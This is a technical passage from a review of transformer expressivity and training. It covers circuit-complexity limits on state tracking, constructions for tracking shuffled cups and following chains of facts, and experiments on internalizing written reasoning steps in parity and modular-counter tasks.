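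Proving that TC0 differs from NC1 would only require showing that threshold circuits of every fixed depth need at least n^1.01 gates to track five cups. Tracking can be split into short blocks, with the same kind of circuit first solving each block and then combining the results. By splitting repeatedly, we could turn any polynomial-size, fixed-depth threshold circuit for tracking into one with fewer than n^1.01 gates and a larger fixed depth. The n^1.01 bound would therefore rule out all such polynomial-size circuits. No one has proved even this modest bound.

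If the conjecture were false, fixed-depth circuits could solve the five-cup task, but they might need thousands of layers, far more than any current model has. So a disproof wouldn't necessarily make these tasks easier to internalize.

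## Do the limits bind at the lengths of real problems?

The TC0 limit applies to inputs that grow without bound. A real model has, say, 60 layers and takes inputs of limited length, and a large enough lookup table can solve any task on such inputs in one step. The useful question is how many steps of reasoning a model of a given depth and width can do in a single forward pass.

In the problem of the ball under five cups, there are ten possible swaps, so a single table covering every list of 25 swaps would need at least 10²⁵ rows. Layers can divide the work, though. If each layer looks up the combined effect of three swaps, its table needs 5,000 rows, one for each position of the ball and each of the 1,000 possible triples. Nine such layers can handle all 25 swaps, so a 12-layer model has enough layers.

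Tables stop being practical soon after that. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) consider a network that carries out T steps in √T layers, each handling √T steps by lookup. If each of 1,024 steps can be any of the 120 rearrangements of five cups, the network needs 32 layers, each with a table of about 10⁶⁶ rows. To exclude such solutions, they look for networks whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

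### 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds

A semiautomaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input symbol. The five cups with their shuffles are an example. A shortcut is a network that computes every state correctly with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of steps T. Liu and colleagues prove that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth grows like log T, because neighboring steps can be merged before the current state is computed.

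With 1,024 shuffles of five cups, each position in the text can hold one shuffle as a five-entry list of where each cup's contents go. In the first round, position 2 fetches the list at position 1 and merges it with its own, position 4 does the same with position 3, and so on. In the second round, position 4 fetches from position 2, and position 8 from position 6. In the tenth round, position 1,024 fetches from position 512 and then holds the combined effect of all 1,024 shuffles.

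If the first shuffle moves the contents of cup 1 to cup 3, and the second moves the contents of cup 3 to cup 5, the merged list begins with 5. For each of the five starting cups, the MLP checks the five places where the first shuffle could have sent the contents and copies the matching entry of the second list, so a merge takes only 25 checks. For a semiautomaton with |Q| states, Liu and colleagues' construction stores on the order of |Q| numbers at each position and has an MLP width on the order of |Q|².

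The ten rounds contain 1,023 merges, as many as merging the shuffles one after another, but they finish sooner because the merges within a round run in parallel. The model has to compute where each stretch of shuffles would move a ball from every cup, because the ball's position at the start of the stretch hasn't been computed yet. This takes little compute for five cups, but for a machine with 30 bits of memory, each stretch would need a list of about a billion entries, one for each possible state.

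Some semiautomata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with T at all. Parity needs only one layer, but looking up whether the count of 1s is odd takes an MLP width on the order of T, one row for each possible count. Liu and colleagues also give a two-layer shortcut for an elevator that ignores "up" on the top floor and "down" on the bottom floor. The network finds the last time the elevator was at either end and adds up the moves since then. (This version needs an extra operation that takes a maximum.)

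"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" extends constant depth to every solvable semiautomaton, meaning one whose moves, unlike shuffles of five cups, can't be combined to compute AND gates nested to any depth. However, for a semiautomaton with |Q| states, the guaranteed depth grows like |Q|² log |Q|, and the guaranteed MLP width includes a term of about |Q| to the power 2^|Q|. With four states, and ignoring the constants the formulas omit, this comes to 32 layers and a width of 4 billion. The logarithmic-depth construction, which combines steps in pairs, needs only ten rounds for 1,024 steps. Constant depth is an advantage for very long inputs, but at realistic lengths the general constant-depth construction can be worse than the logarithmic one.

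### How many layers does each round take?

Liu and colleagues' pairing construction uses different weights for each input length, unusual position encodings and no residual connections (which add a block's result to what the position already held). In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal remove these simplifications. They prove that, for inputs of n symbols, a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognize any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Tracking five cups is a task of this kind.

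Much of the extra depth is used in each round to compute which positions still take part, which requires division with remainder, and to clear old values so that they don't interfere with new ones. A second version repeats one block of eight layers once per round and adds nine layers at the end. It needs 89 layers for 1,024 shuffles, compared with 45 for the first version, but the same weights work at every length.

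By the first formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols, 60 layers for 8,192, and 80 layers for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives about 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) These are guarantees from one construction, so a model with 32 layers might handle far more than 64 symbols.

Their experiments suggest that it does. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements of A5, the even rearrangements of five objects. The models had to give the running product at every position. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, at a width of 512, the researchers recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95%, using the best of several training runs. The results lie close to the line

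d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n is the length reached.

On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 elements, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 313. The construction guarantees only 16 elements for 24 layers. But doubling the length takes a similar number of extra layers, 4 in the construction and 4.8 in the trained models. If the line continued to 60 layers, it would reach more than 50,000 elements, though nobody has tested whether training still works at that depth.

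Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this line, which puts 100 elements at 16 layers. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every semiautomaton, including the shuffles of five objects, some model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. The more complex semiautomata needed deeper models. The accuracies are the best of 20 runs each, and training was unstable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one-pass models mostly did no better than guessing on five objects.

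### Why width is a poor substitute for depth

Merrill and Sabharwal also kept the depth at 6 layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. The length reached followed

n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7,

where w is the width. Doubling the width therefore adds about seven elements, however long the sequence already is. To reach the 313 elements that 24 layers manage at a width of 512, a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion. This extrapolates a long way from four data points, but it illustrates how quickly the cost grows.

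The trained models still do much better than lookup tables would. A table that takes in one more element of A5 needs 60 times as many rows, so doubling the width of six layers of pure lookup would let them take in only about one more element in total.

This matches the theory. Fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width stay within TC0, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the width needed to track five cups must eventually grow faster than any polynomial as the number of shuffles increases. A modest number of added layers can replace a long chain of shuffles, while widening the model replaces only a little more of the chain.

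### Following chains of facts

Many reasoning problems look more like following a chain of references, where A leads to B and B leads to C, than like tracking a small system. Pairing works for these chains too.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, estimate how many such steps fit into one pass. Their prompts list facts as pairs of numbers in scrambled order and end with a starting number. The model has to give the number a fixed number of steps along the chain. Their estimate for L attention layers is a maximum of between

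2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

steps, depending on the order of the facts.

With three layers, the lower figure is 3 steps and the upper one is 4. Suppose the facts are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the question is where A leads after four steps.

1. In the first layer, the second symbol of each fact picks up the first, so that one position holds the whole fact.
2. In the second layer, each position collects everything held by earlier positions with which it shares a symbol. The question token, A, finds A→B and picks up B. If C→D comes after both B→C and D→E in the text, it collects both and holds the whole stretch from B to E.
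3. In the third layer, the question token uses B to find that stretch and gets E.

If D→E comes after C→D instead, no position holds the whole stretch in time, and the question token gets only as far as D. The two figures differ because a position can join two stretches per layer whatever the order, but three if the order is favorable.

A trained three-layer model behaved much as the estimate predicts. It solved almost all three-step problems, 46% of four-step problems and 25% of five-step problems. On four-step problems, it was right about 90% of the time when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise.

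By this estimate, a 12-layer model could do at least 2,047 steps, but the estimate assumes that information moves only by the matching rules in the example and that each position has room for everything it collects. After 12 layers, the last position would hold at least 2,048 different numbers. Width already mattered with three layers. Tian and colleagues found that accuracy on three steps was 10% at a width of 64, 72% at 256 and 99.6% at 512. They trained mainly three-layer models because deeper ones are much harder to train, as they would have to learn exponentially longer chains.

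A transformer doesn't need to store every intermediate result. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, who built a constant-width transformer that follows k links in a closely related task using ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or 12 layers for 1,024 links. Sanford and colleagues also showed that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing and limits on model size.

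When each item can lead to several others, the task is to decide whether any route connects two given items. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can do this for a network of n items. The prompt contains a table of which items link directly to which. In each round, one layer checks, for every combination of items i, k and j, whether the routes found so far lead from i to k and from k to j. The next layer records that i leads to j if both hold for at least one k. Each round doubles the maximum length of the routes covered.

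The construction runs its checks at n³ blank tokens added to the prompt, where n is the number of items. A depth of 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion items, but the prompt would contain about 10²⁸ blank tokens. A context of a million tokens has room for at most 99 items, and 32 layers are enough for those, so the binding limit for this construction is context size. It also uses some attention heads that can look at later tokens, which the usual language models don't have.

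### Steps that do not merge

Merging works when a model can compactly describe the effect of a stretch of steps without knowing the state at its start. Tasks that are complete for P, such as evaluating a general circuit, don't seem to allow this. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even transformers whose depth grows like a power of log n can't do these tasks unless P equals NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of such depth can solve. Most theorists expect P and NC to differ.

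A long chain alone doesn't make a circuit hard to compress. If each of 1,024 gates in a chain combines the previous gate's output with one new input bit, the chain is a two-state machine, and ten rounds of merging adjacent steps in pairs are enough to compute its output. The hard circuits carry many values forward at every level and mix them, so there is usually no compact description of what 100 levels do.

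A layer can still compute a few levels at once by lookup. If the wiring is fixed and every gate has two inputs, a value three levels up depends on at most 8 earlier values, which requires a table of 256 rows. Four levels require 65,536 rows and five require about 4 billion. Lookup can therefore cover only a handful of levels per layer, so the number of layers needed stays roughly proportional to the number of dependent steps.

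The next table compares known constructions for 1,024 steps.

| Task | Layers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 1,024 bits | 1 (Liu and colleagues) | An MLP width on the order of 1,024 |
| Five cups, 1,024 shuffles | 45 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Weights chosen for this length |
| A chain of 1,024 links | 12 (Sanford and colleagues) | Constant width |
| Any route among 1,024 items | 38 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | About a billion blank tokens |
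| A circuit with 1,024 levels | 2,048 (two layers per level) | A token for every gate and wire |

The figures come from constructions with different idealizations, so small differences between them mean little. For example, tracking cups should be no harder than following links, although the table lists more layers for it. The large gap is between the last row and the others. At two layers per level, a 60-layer model can evaluate circuits 30 levels deep, and doubling the model's depth only raises that to 60. For tasks whose steps can be merged, doubling the number of steps takes a few more layers.

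### A limit that needs no conjecture

The claim that certain steps don't merge rests on unproven conjectures. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove a limit on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Earlier unconditional results covered only a single layer. For example, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer can't reliably apply one function to the result of another if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters.

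The prompt in Chen and colleagues' task contains L long tables, one for each step, with the last step's table first. The result of each step gives the row to look up in the next step's table. From the second step on, the model also needs to know which column to use, and the prompt gives this only at the end.

This arrangement prevents merging. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the positions inside the tables have no information about which columns matter, and merging there would require merging the tables for every possible choice of columns. The positions at the end have that information, but each lookup they make depends on the result of the previous one.

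L + 1 layers are enough for the task, even in a very small model. But L layers fail whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where n is the prompt length, H the number of attention heads, d the number of values each head handles and p the number of bits per value. If every token could attend to the whole prompt, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough. A one-layer model that writes L steps can also do the task, which Chen and colleagues present as the first benefit of a chain of thought proved without any conjecture.

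The proof treats each layer as a round of messages. A position can receive only about H · d · p bits per round, and positions in the long tables can't receive information about what is needed at the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues show that after L rounds, many versions of the last table still produce the same state at the final position, although they require different answers.

At realistic widths, the limit does not bind at any practical prompt length. A model with 28 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value has H · d · p = 57,344. Even with only two layers, the inequality would hold only for prompts of at least about 10^1,218 tokens. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the threshold for three actual models with 28 to 64 layers, and the lowest was about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

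The argument fails for shorter prompts because one position can receive 57,344 bits in a layer, enough for an entire table of 4,096 entries at 12 bits each. In principle, the position could copy the table and do the lookups itself. The theorem also allows the MLP to compute any function, so real models, whose MLPs are far weaker, could fail at much shorter lengths. The proof shows that one layer per dependent step is sometimes unavoidable, but it doesn't establish whether a 60-layer model can do 60 or 600 steps of this kind on a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

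### Failures well inside the limits

Language models often fail at lengths where none of these limits applies. Kurtulush gave three models grade-school word problems from GSM8K, which take between 2 and 8 steps, and allowed only a short answer with no written steps. The 28-layer model got 23% right, compared with 91% when it wrote out its steps. The 64-layer model got 40% right, compared with 94%. As problems required more dependent steps, accuracy fell when the models answered directly but hardly changed when they wrote out their steps.

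Kurtulush classifies GSM8K as P-complete, but its problems take at most eight steps, and completeness applies only to problems whose inputs can grow without limit. Even if each step takes several layers, 64 layers should be enough for most of GSM8K. Nobody had trained these models to drop their written steps on such problems, whereas Mistral 7B got 51% right after learning to do this through stepwise internalization. So some of the failure probably comes from what the models learned, not from their depth.

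## Why does direct training fail on tasks that one pass could compute?

Models trained directly got no nine-digit products right, although a fixed number of layers is enough for multiplication. Theorists can prove that direct training fails on a simpler task, which helps explain such failures.

The task is to find the parity of a hidden subset of bits. Someone secretly picks k of the d positions in a string of bits. Each training example is a random string, labeled 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 1011 has label 1 and the string 1001 has label 0. The model is given only strings and labels, and must label new strings correctly.

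One transformer layer can compute this for any secret. Attention gives equal weight to the secret positions and none to the others, which yields the number of 1s at those positions up to a fixed factor. The MLP then maps that number to 0 or 1. Training only has to identify the secret positions.

### Why the answers give no direction

If the label of a four-bit string is the parity of the bits at secret positions 1, 3 and 4, a model that computes the parity of positions 1 and 3 labels 8 of the 16 strings correctly. A model that uses only position 2 does equally well, so finding two of the three secret positions doesn't improve accuracy. This is because when two subsets differ, some position belongs to just one of them, and flipping the bit there changes one parity but not the other. The strings therefore form eight pairs, and the two parities agree on exactly one string in each pair.

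The gradient has the same problem. Tsilivis and colleagues analyze a one-layer model that multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed zigzag function, which is 0 at even whole numbers, 1 at odd ones and linear in between. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient for a position's weight is the share of strings in which the label and the bit at that position are both 1. When the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, this share is 4/16 at every position, including the irrelevant position 2. The first training step therefore changes all four weights equally, as it would for any other secret with at least two positions.

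Four bits have only 15 non-empty subsets, so training might still find the right one by chance, but for longer strings this is practically impossible. The secret subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the labels and the change in the model's output as its weights are adjusted. Different parities are uncorrelated, so no change in output can correlate strongly with many of them. Averaged over N possible secrets, the squared correlation is at most the mean square of the change divided by N.

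With 16 secret positions out of 30, N is about 145 million, so the signal is typically at most 1/12,000 of the size of the change. Sampling noise would hide the signal unless the change were averaged over about 145 million examples. With 50 secret positions out of 100, N is about 10²⁹.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) turns a bound on the gradient's variance across secrets into a theorem about training on finite samples. The theorem allows the computed gradient a small error that shrinks like a power of 1/d. If the model's gradients are at most polynomially large, this error prevents any method that uses only polynomially many gradients from learning the secret. The trained model's average squared error is then almost 1, about the same as always outputting 0, since the labels are −1 and 1.

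The examples contain enough information to find the secret. The string 1001 has label 0, so either positions 1 and 4 are both secret or neither is. Each example gives an equation like this, and about d of them are usually enough. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds the secret in about d³ steps. Kim and Suzuki point this out and add that neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can in principle solve parity in polynomial time too. Their theorem applies when the model processes each example separately and learns only from the averaged gradient. Wrong labels make the task harder because Gaussian elimination no longer works, and Tsilivis and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm is known for this noisy version.

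### What written steps add

A chain of thought for this task can list running parities. For the string 1011 and the secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the model writes 1 (position 1), then 0 (positions 1 and 3), then 1 (all three). Each step adds only one new position, so training can find the positions one by one.

The table shows each weight's gradient, in sixteenths, at the start of four kinds of training. The last two rows come from deleting written steps from the left, as in stepwise internalization.

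| What the model has to predict | Weights at the start | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, with direct training | All zero | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The first written step | All zero | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The second step, with the first deleted | On position 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The answer, with both earlier steps deleted | On positions 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

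The model in the last row has to predict the same answer from the same input as the directly trained model. But it already uses positions 1 and 3, so only position 4 is missing. The gradient at position 4 is twice as large as elsewhere, and further training steps undo the smaller changes at the other positions.

Writing such a chain of thought requires knowing the secret. The training data therefore contains that knowledge in a form that gradient descent can use, and internalization moves it into the weights. Multiplication may work similarly, since direct training succeeded once it included an extra signal for the column totals, but the hardness theorem doesn't cover multiplication.

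### One layer, with one new position per phase

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this procedure works for any number of bits d and secret positions k. Training has k phases. In the first phase, the model sees the full chain of thought, and each later phase deletes one more step from the left. Every phase uses a fresh batch of at least

B = C · d³ · log(kT/δ)

examples, where C is a constant, T is the number of gradient steps per phase (proportional to d) and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

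With probability at least 1 − δ, the model writes every step correctly for every possible string after the first phase. After the last phase, it gives the answer for every string in one pass. This is internalization in the strict sense, and one layer is enough for any k.

The proof uses a constant C of at least 131,072, so for 20-bit strings the formula requires more than a billion examples per phase, although only about a million different strings exist. In practice, the same model learned the task with 20 bits and 9 secret positions using batches of only 1,024.

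This model is much simpler than a real transformer. Its attention has no softmax (the step that makes attention weights add up to one), and its scores depend only on position. The MLP is the fixed zigzag function, so the model can tell odd from even before training starts and only has to learn which bits to add. Each phase ends by rounding the weights to whole numbers, though the experiment worked without rounding. The researchers think the fixed MLP is the main reason their theorem doesn't show the weakness on unfamiliar inputs that they found in their state-tracking models, which also had to learn their MLPs.

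### One layer for each level of the tree

Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a deeper model trained with their level-by-level schedule. In each of the log₂ k stages, one layer learns to compute one level of the tree of pairwise parities.

Here the bits are −1 and 1, so the parity of two bits is their product. To compute it, a position attends equally to both bits, which gives an average of −1, 0 or 1. A fixed function then maps 0 to −1, and maps both −1 and 1 to 1. For example, 1 and −1 average to 0, which maps to −1, their product.

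At the start of training, attention is uniform, so the average covers all earlier positions. Near zero, the fixed function behaves like the square of this average, which contains the product of every pair of bits. The product of the right pair therefore adds a term of order 1/d² to the gradient, and a batch somewhat larger than d² can detect this term. The parity of 16 bits would appear only in the sixteenth and higher powers of the average, where its contribution is much smaller.

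In the proof, each stage takes a single gradient step with a large learning rate and then rounds the weights. Rounding leaves large weights on the two correct positions and zeros elsewhere. It also cancels the tiny changes that later stages would make to layers already trained.

Huang and colleagues tested a four-layer version with 30 bits and 16 secret positions, using 500 ordinary training steps per stage. The error jumped whenever a level disappeared from the text, then quickly fell back to almost zero. The final model had trained on at most a million examples, far fewer than the 145 million possible secrets, and it answered all 2,000 new strings correctly.

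The layered arrangement is partly built into the model. Fixed gates let each layer update only the positions for its own level, and a mask stops positions from attending to their own level or higher ones. The attention patterns confirm that training finds the right pairs, but they can't show whether an ordinary transformer would also compute one level per layer. The model also keeps k − 1 blank tokens in place of the written steps, which give it space to compute a level's results in parallel.

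| | Tsilivis and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | log₂ k |
| Training phases | k | log₂ k |
| Examples per phase | About d³, times a logarithm | Slightly more than d² |
| Method after training | Add up the secret bits, then check whether the total is odd | Combine the secret bits in pairs, level by level |
| Blank tokens needed | None | k − 1 |
| What training changes | Attention weights | Attention weights |

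Neither the flat nor the layered method needs a layer for every written step. The flat method works because parity depends only on a count, and it needs an MLP that can handle every possible count. Tracking five shuffled cups has no comparable fixed-depth method unless TC0 equals NC1, but the layered method's merging in pairs works for that task too. The layered method is therefore a more plausible model for serial tasks, though the theorem covers only parity.

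### Mixing long and short chains

Training on a random mixture of all the curriculum's stages can replace going through them in order, on hidden parity as well as on the counting tasks described earlier. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on parity with 25 bits and 12 secret positions, and flipped 10% of the labels to make the task harder.

The model was a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, not a transformer, so it couldn't write steps. Instead, it received up to 11 hints as additional inputs. The first hint was the bit at the first secret position, the second was the parity of the bits at the first two secret positions, and so on. With all the hints, the network only had to combine the eleventh hint with one more bit. To remove hints, the researchers replaced them with random bits, starting with the eleventh.

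They compared three ways of training, each with 600,000 steps of 64 examples:

- Direct training never provided useful hints, and the network failed to learn the task.
- The curriculum removed one more hint at each of 12 stages, and the network learned it.
- The mixture picked one of the 12 stages at random for each step, and the network learned it too.

All three were tested without useful hints. The mixture included only about 50,000 steps on this version of the task, while direct training used it for all 600,000. Direct training also saw about 38 million examples, more than the number of different 25-bit strings, so it didn't fail for lack of data. The easier examples in the mixture probably teach the network some of the secret positions, which makes the harder examples learnable.

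The experiment used only three random seeds, and the researchers tested mixtures in transformers on counters, not hidden parity. They note that a mixture requires no removal schedule and resembles natural text, where some explanations are long and others short. If this carries over to language models, they might internalize some reasoning without anyone deliberately removing the written steps.

### Are trained transformers weaker than TC0?

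Transformers also struggle with ordinary parity on long strings, which a hidden subset can't explain because every position counts. Amiri and colleagues stress that the two problems are different, and attribute the difficulty of ordinary parity to its sensitivity, the average number of positions, over all inputs, where flipping a bit changes the answer. On four bits, parity has a sensitivity of 4 because every flip changes the answer, while AND has a sensitivity of only 0.5 because most flips leave its answer at 0.

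Hahn and Rofin, whose work Amiri and colleagues build on, show that if a function's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, transformers can represent it only at sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error. Training rarely settles there. In the one-layer parity model, if every weight is off by 0.01, the total is off by 0.1 for a string of ten 1s, which does little harm, but by 1 for a string of a hundred 1s, which turns even into odd. In the theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues, rounding removes such errors, but ordinary training has no rounding step.

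The middle digits of a product are highly sensitive to the digits of the factors, while the digits of a sum are not. This fits the observation that transformers learn addition much more easily than multiplication. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few tokens.

Amiri and colleagues then prove how many written steps such tasks need under hard attention, where each head attends to only one position. They consider this a reasonable simplification because many attention heads in language models focus on just a few positions. For parity, the length of the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits N.

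The proof fixes some input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Suppose we fix 100 of 1,000 bits, and every number inside the model then depends on at most 5 of the remaining 900. With 2 layers and 2 heads per layer, fixing 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 more bits is enough to determine one written token. Fixing 200 bits beyond the first 100 therefore determines a chain of 10 tokens, including the answer, and leaves 700 bits free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some inputs. A chain that is always right needs at least 900 / 20 = 45 tokens, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of input bits, N.

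The same method gives the bound for multiplication described earlier, and a similar one for the median of N numbers. A task that a finite-state machine can do needs no written steps if it is in AC0, and otherwise needs a number proportional to the input length. Under hard attention, parity therefore needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to the input, as tracking five cups does, even though only the cup task is thought to be outside TC0. Blank tokens don't help unless their number grows faster than any polynomial.

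Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits. The models succeeded with a full chain of thought and with chains that included only every second or third step, but failed with much shorter ones. Rows of dots didn't help them with longer inputs, whereas London and Kanade's two-layer models learned parity only with pause tokens. The shortened-chain experiments don't test stepwise internalization, which removes steps gradually, because the models were trained on the shortened chains from the start.

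Real transformers can exceed the hard-attention limit, as Li and colleagues' one-layer parity models did. The nine-digit multiplication model is a less clear counterexample because it writes the lower digits of the answer before the middle ones, and under the theorem those digits count as written steps.

Sensitivity and the missing gradient signal lead to different expectations about longer inputs. If the missing signal is the only obstacle, a model that has learned from written steps should be able to do without them at any length its size allows. If sharp minima are also an obstacle, gradually removing the steps should work on short inputs and become less reliable on longer ones, even for tasks in TC0. The failure on eleven-digit multiplication fits the second expectation, but limited training time could also explain it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic transformer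 can learn these tasks with a chain that grows more slowly than the input. The hidden-parity experiments used at most 30 bits, so they can't answer this.

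## What do models learn when state tracking is internalized?

A written solution to a state-tracking problem lists the states in order. A model that no longer writes them could still go through them inside its layers, or it could reach the final state by a shortcut. To find out which happens, Tsilivis and colleagues removed the written steps from small transformers trained on two kinds of task.

Most of the experiments use counters. A counter modulo n adds each input to its current state and keeps the remainder after division by n. With n = 5 and a start at 0, the inputs 3, 4 and 1 lead to the states 3, 2 and 3. The other task is tracking three objects through a list of instructions, each of which does nothing, swaps two objects or shifts all of them one place to the left. The inputs are random, and each problem has 15, 20 or 25 steps.

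The standard model had 4 layers, a width of 512, an MLP width of 2,048 and 128 attention heads. Training took 50,000 steps for a counter and 200,000 for three objects, with 128 new sequences per step. The training steps were divided equally among the stages of removal, so a 25-step counter had 2,000 training steps to adjust to each deletion. A run counted as a success if the model got more than 95% of final states right on new sequences, and each reported result is the share of successes among 30 random seeds.

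| Training | What the model writes at the end | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The final state | The models don't learn the tasks |
| Written steps | Every state | The models learn the tasks, and do almost as well on inputs drawn differently |
| Steps removed from the left | The final state | Often; about one run in three for the counters modulo 3, 5 and 7 |
| Steps removed from the right | The final state | None for the counters modulo 3, 5 and 7 |

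Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure of removal from the right to the MLP, which has the same weights at every position but must do two different computations during removal. For most written states it adds one input to the previous state, but for the state after the gap it must add many inputs at once. The model can use its position in the text to determine which computation to do. When steps are removed from the left, the long sum always falls right after the question, but when they are removed from the right, its position changes at every stage. Deng and colleagues had guessed that right removal leaves the model too few positions to compute in. Both explanations fit the results, and both could be true.

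The researchers also tried a third schedule, in which the model writes states at intervals that grow with each stage. In stage 3, for example, it writes the states after 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps. This schedule worked better than left removal for models with very few layers.

### Why did width help more than depth?

The researchers got even a one-layer model to internalize the counter modulo 3, although the model was very wide, with a width of 2,048, an MLP width of 8,192 and 512 heads. A one-layer model can't pass an intermediate state to a later layer, so it can't be going through the states in order. It can compute the answer in parallel if attention adds up all the inputs and the MLP turns the total into a remainder. For 25 inputs modulo 3, the total is between 0 and 50, so the MLP has to handle 51 cases.

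Tsilivis and colleagues then compared models of about equal size but different shape on the counter modulo 7 over 25 steps. At about 20 million weights, the shapes were:

| Layers | Width | MLP width |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 344 | 512 |

Wide, shallow models internalized the counter more often than deep, narrow ones. The same was true at two smaller sizes and for counters modulo 11 and 13. The 25-layer models are the most informative because they have a layer for every step and could in principle compute one state per layer, but they did poorly. The researchers conclude that the written steps end up spread over the model's width instead of its depth.

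The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because it comes from success rates, not from the trained models' activations. Deep, narrow transformers are also harder to train in general. The 25-layer models had fewer attention heads per layer than the others (86 against 128) because head size was fixed. In a separate test on the counter modulo 2, adding heads at a fixed width consistently raised the success rate.

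### Why is 12 easier than 11?

The researchers tested counters modulo n for every n from 3 to 17, over 25 steps, with MLP widths of 256 and 2,048. Success rates were noticeably lower when n was prime. Counters modulo 13 and 17 were harder to internalize than those modulo 14, 15 and 16, though they have about as many states and inputs. A wider MLP helped, but less for primes.

Counting modulo 12 can be split into counting modulo 4 and counting modulo 3. For example, the inputs 7, 10 and 5 add up to 22, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 12.

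- Modulo 4, the inputs are 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 6, which leaves 2.
- Modulo 3, the inputs are 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 4, which leaves 1.

Only one number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 and remainder 1 when divided by 3, and that number is 10. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each pair of remainders matches exactly one number from 0 to n − 1 if the two divisors multiply to n and share no factor greater than 1. Because 11 is prime, a counter modulo 11 can't be split this way.

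Tsilivis and colleagues turn this into a transformer that merges inputs in pairs, with ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ layers for T steps. If N₁ to N_m are the prime powers that multiply to n (4 and 3 for n = 12), the MLP width is

4(N₁ + … + N_m) + 2m + 4.

| n | Prime powers | MLP width |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 50 |
| 12 | 4, 3 | 36 |
| 13 | 13 | 58 |
| 16 | 16 | 70 |
| 17 | 17 | 74 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 50 |
| 2,310 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 126 |

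The saving is large when n has many small factors. A counter with 2,310 states needs a narrower MLP than one with 31 states, whose MLP has a width of 130. In the general construction by Liu and colleagues, MLP width grows like n².

The researchers conjecture that the counter modulo 12 is easier to internalize because its solution is smaller and so takes fewer examples to learn. The counter modulo 16 doesn't fit this explanation. By the formula, it should be almost as hard as 17 and harder than 13, because 16 is a power of a single prime and, like 13 and 17, can't be split into coprime factors. But it was easier than both. The models were also far wider than the construction requires, even with an MLP width of 256. For 25 steps the construction takes five layers and the models had only four, so they can't have used it exactly as written.

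A different explanation would also account for 16. Knowing whether the total is odd or even rules out half of the sixteen possible answers, and knowing the remainder modulo 4 rules out half of the rest. A model can therefore learn to count modulo 16 in stages, with a lower error after each one. A counter with a prime modulus contains no smaller counter, so it has no such partial solution to learn first. Tsilivis and colleagues didn't test this idea. If it is right, models learning a composite counter should learn the remainders modulo its smaller factors before the full remainder.

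### What about five objects?

Counters and shuffles of three objects are both solvable, which puts them in TC0, so success with a few layers doesn't contradict the theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that, if TC0 differs from NC1, transformers with an idealized kind of attention and logarithmic precision can track a system at every length if and only if it is solvable. Under that assumption, these transformers can track every counter and shuffles of three objects, but not shuffles of five.

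Tracking five objects, or a P-complete task such as evaluating circuits, would therefore test the limit. Tsilivis and colleagues tried neither, even in their appendices. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers on five objects, but their models always wrote out their steps.

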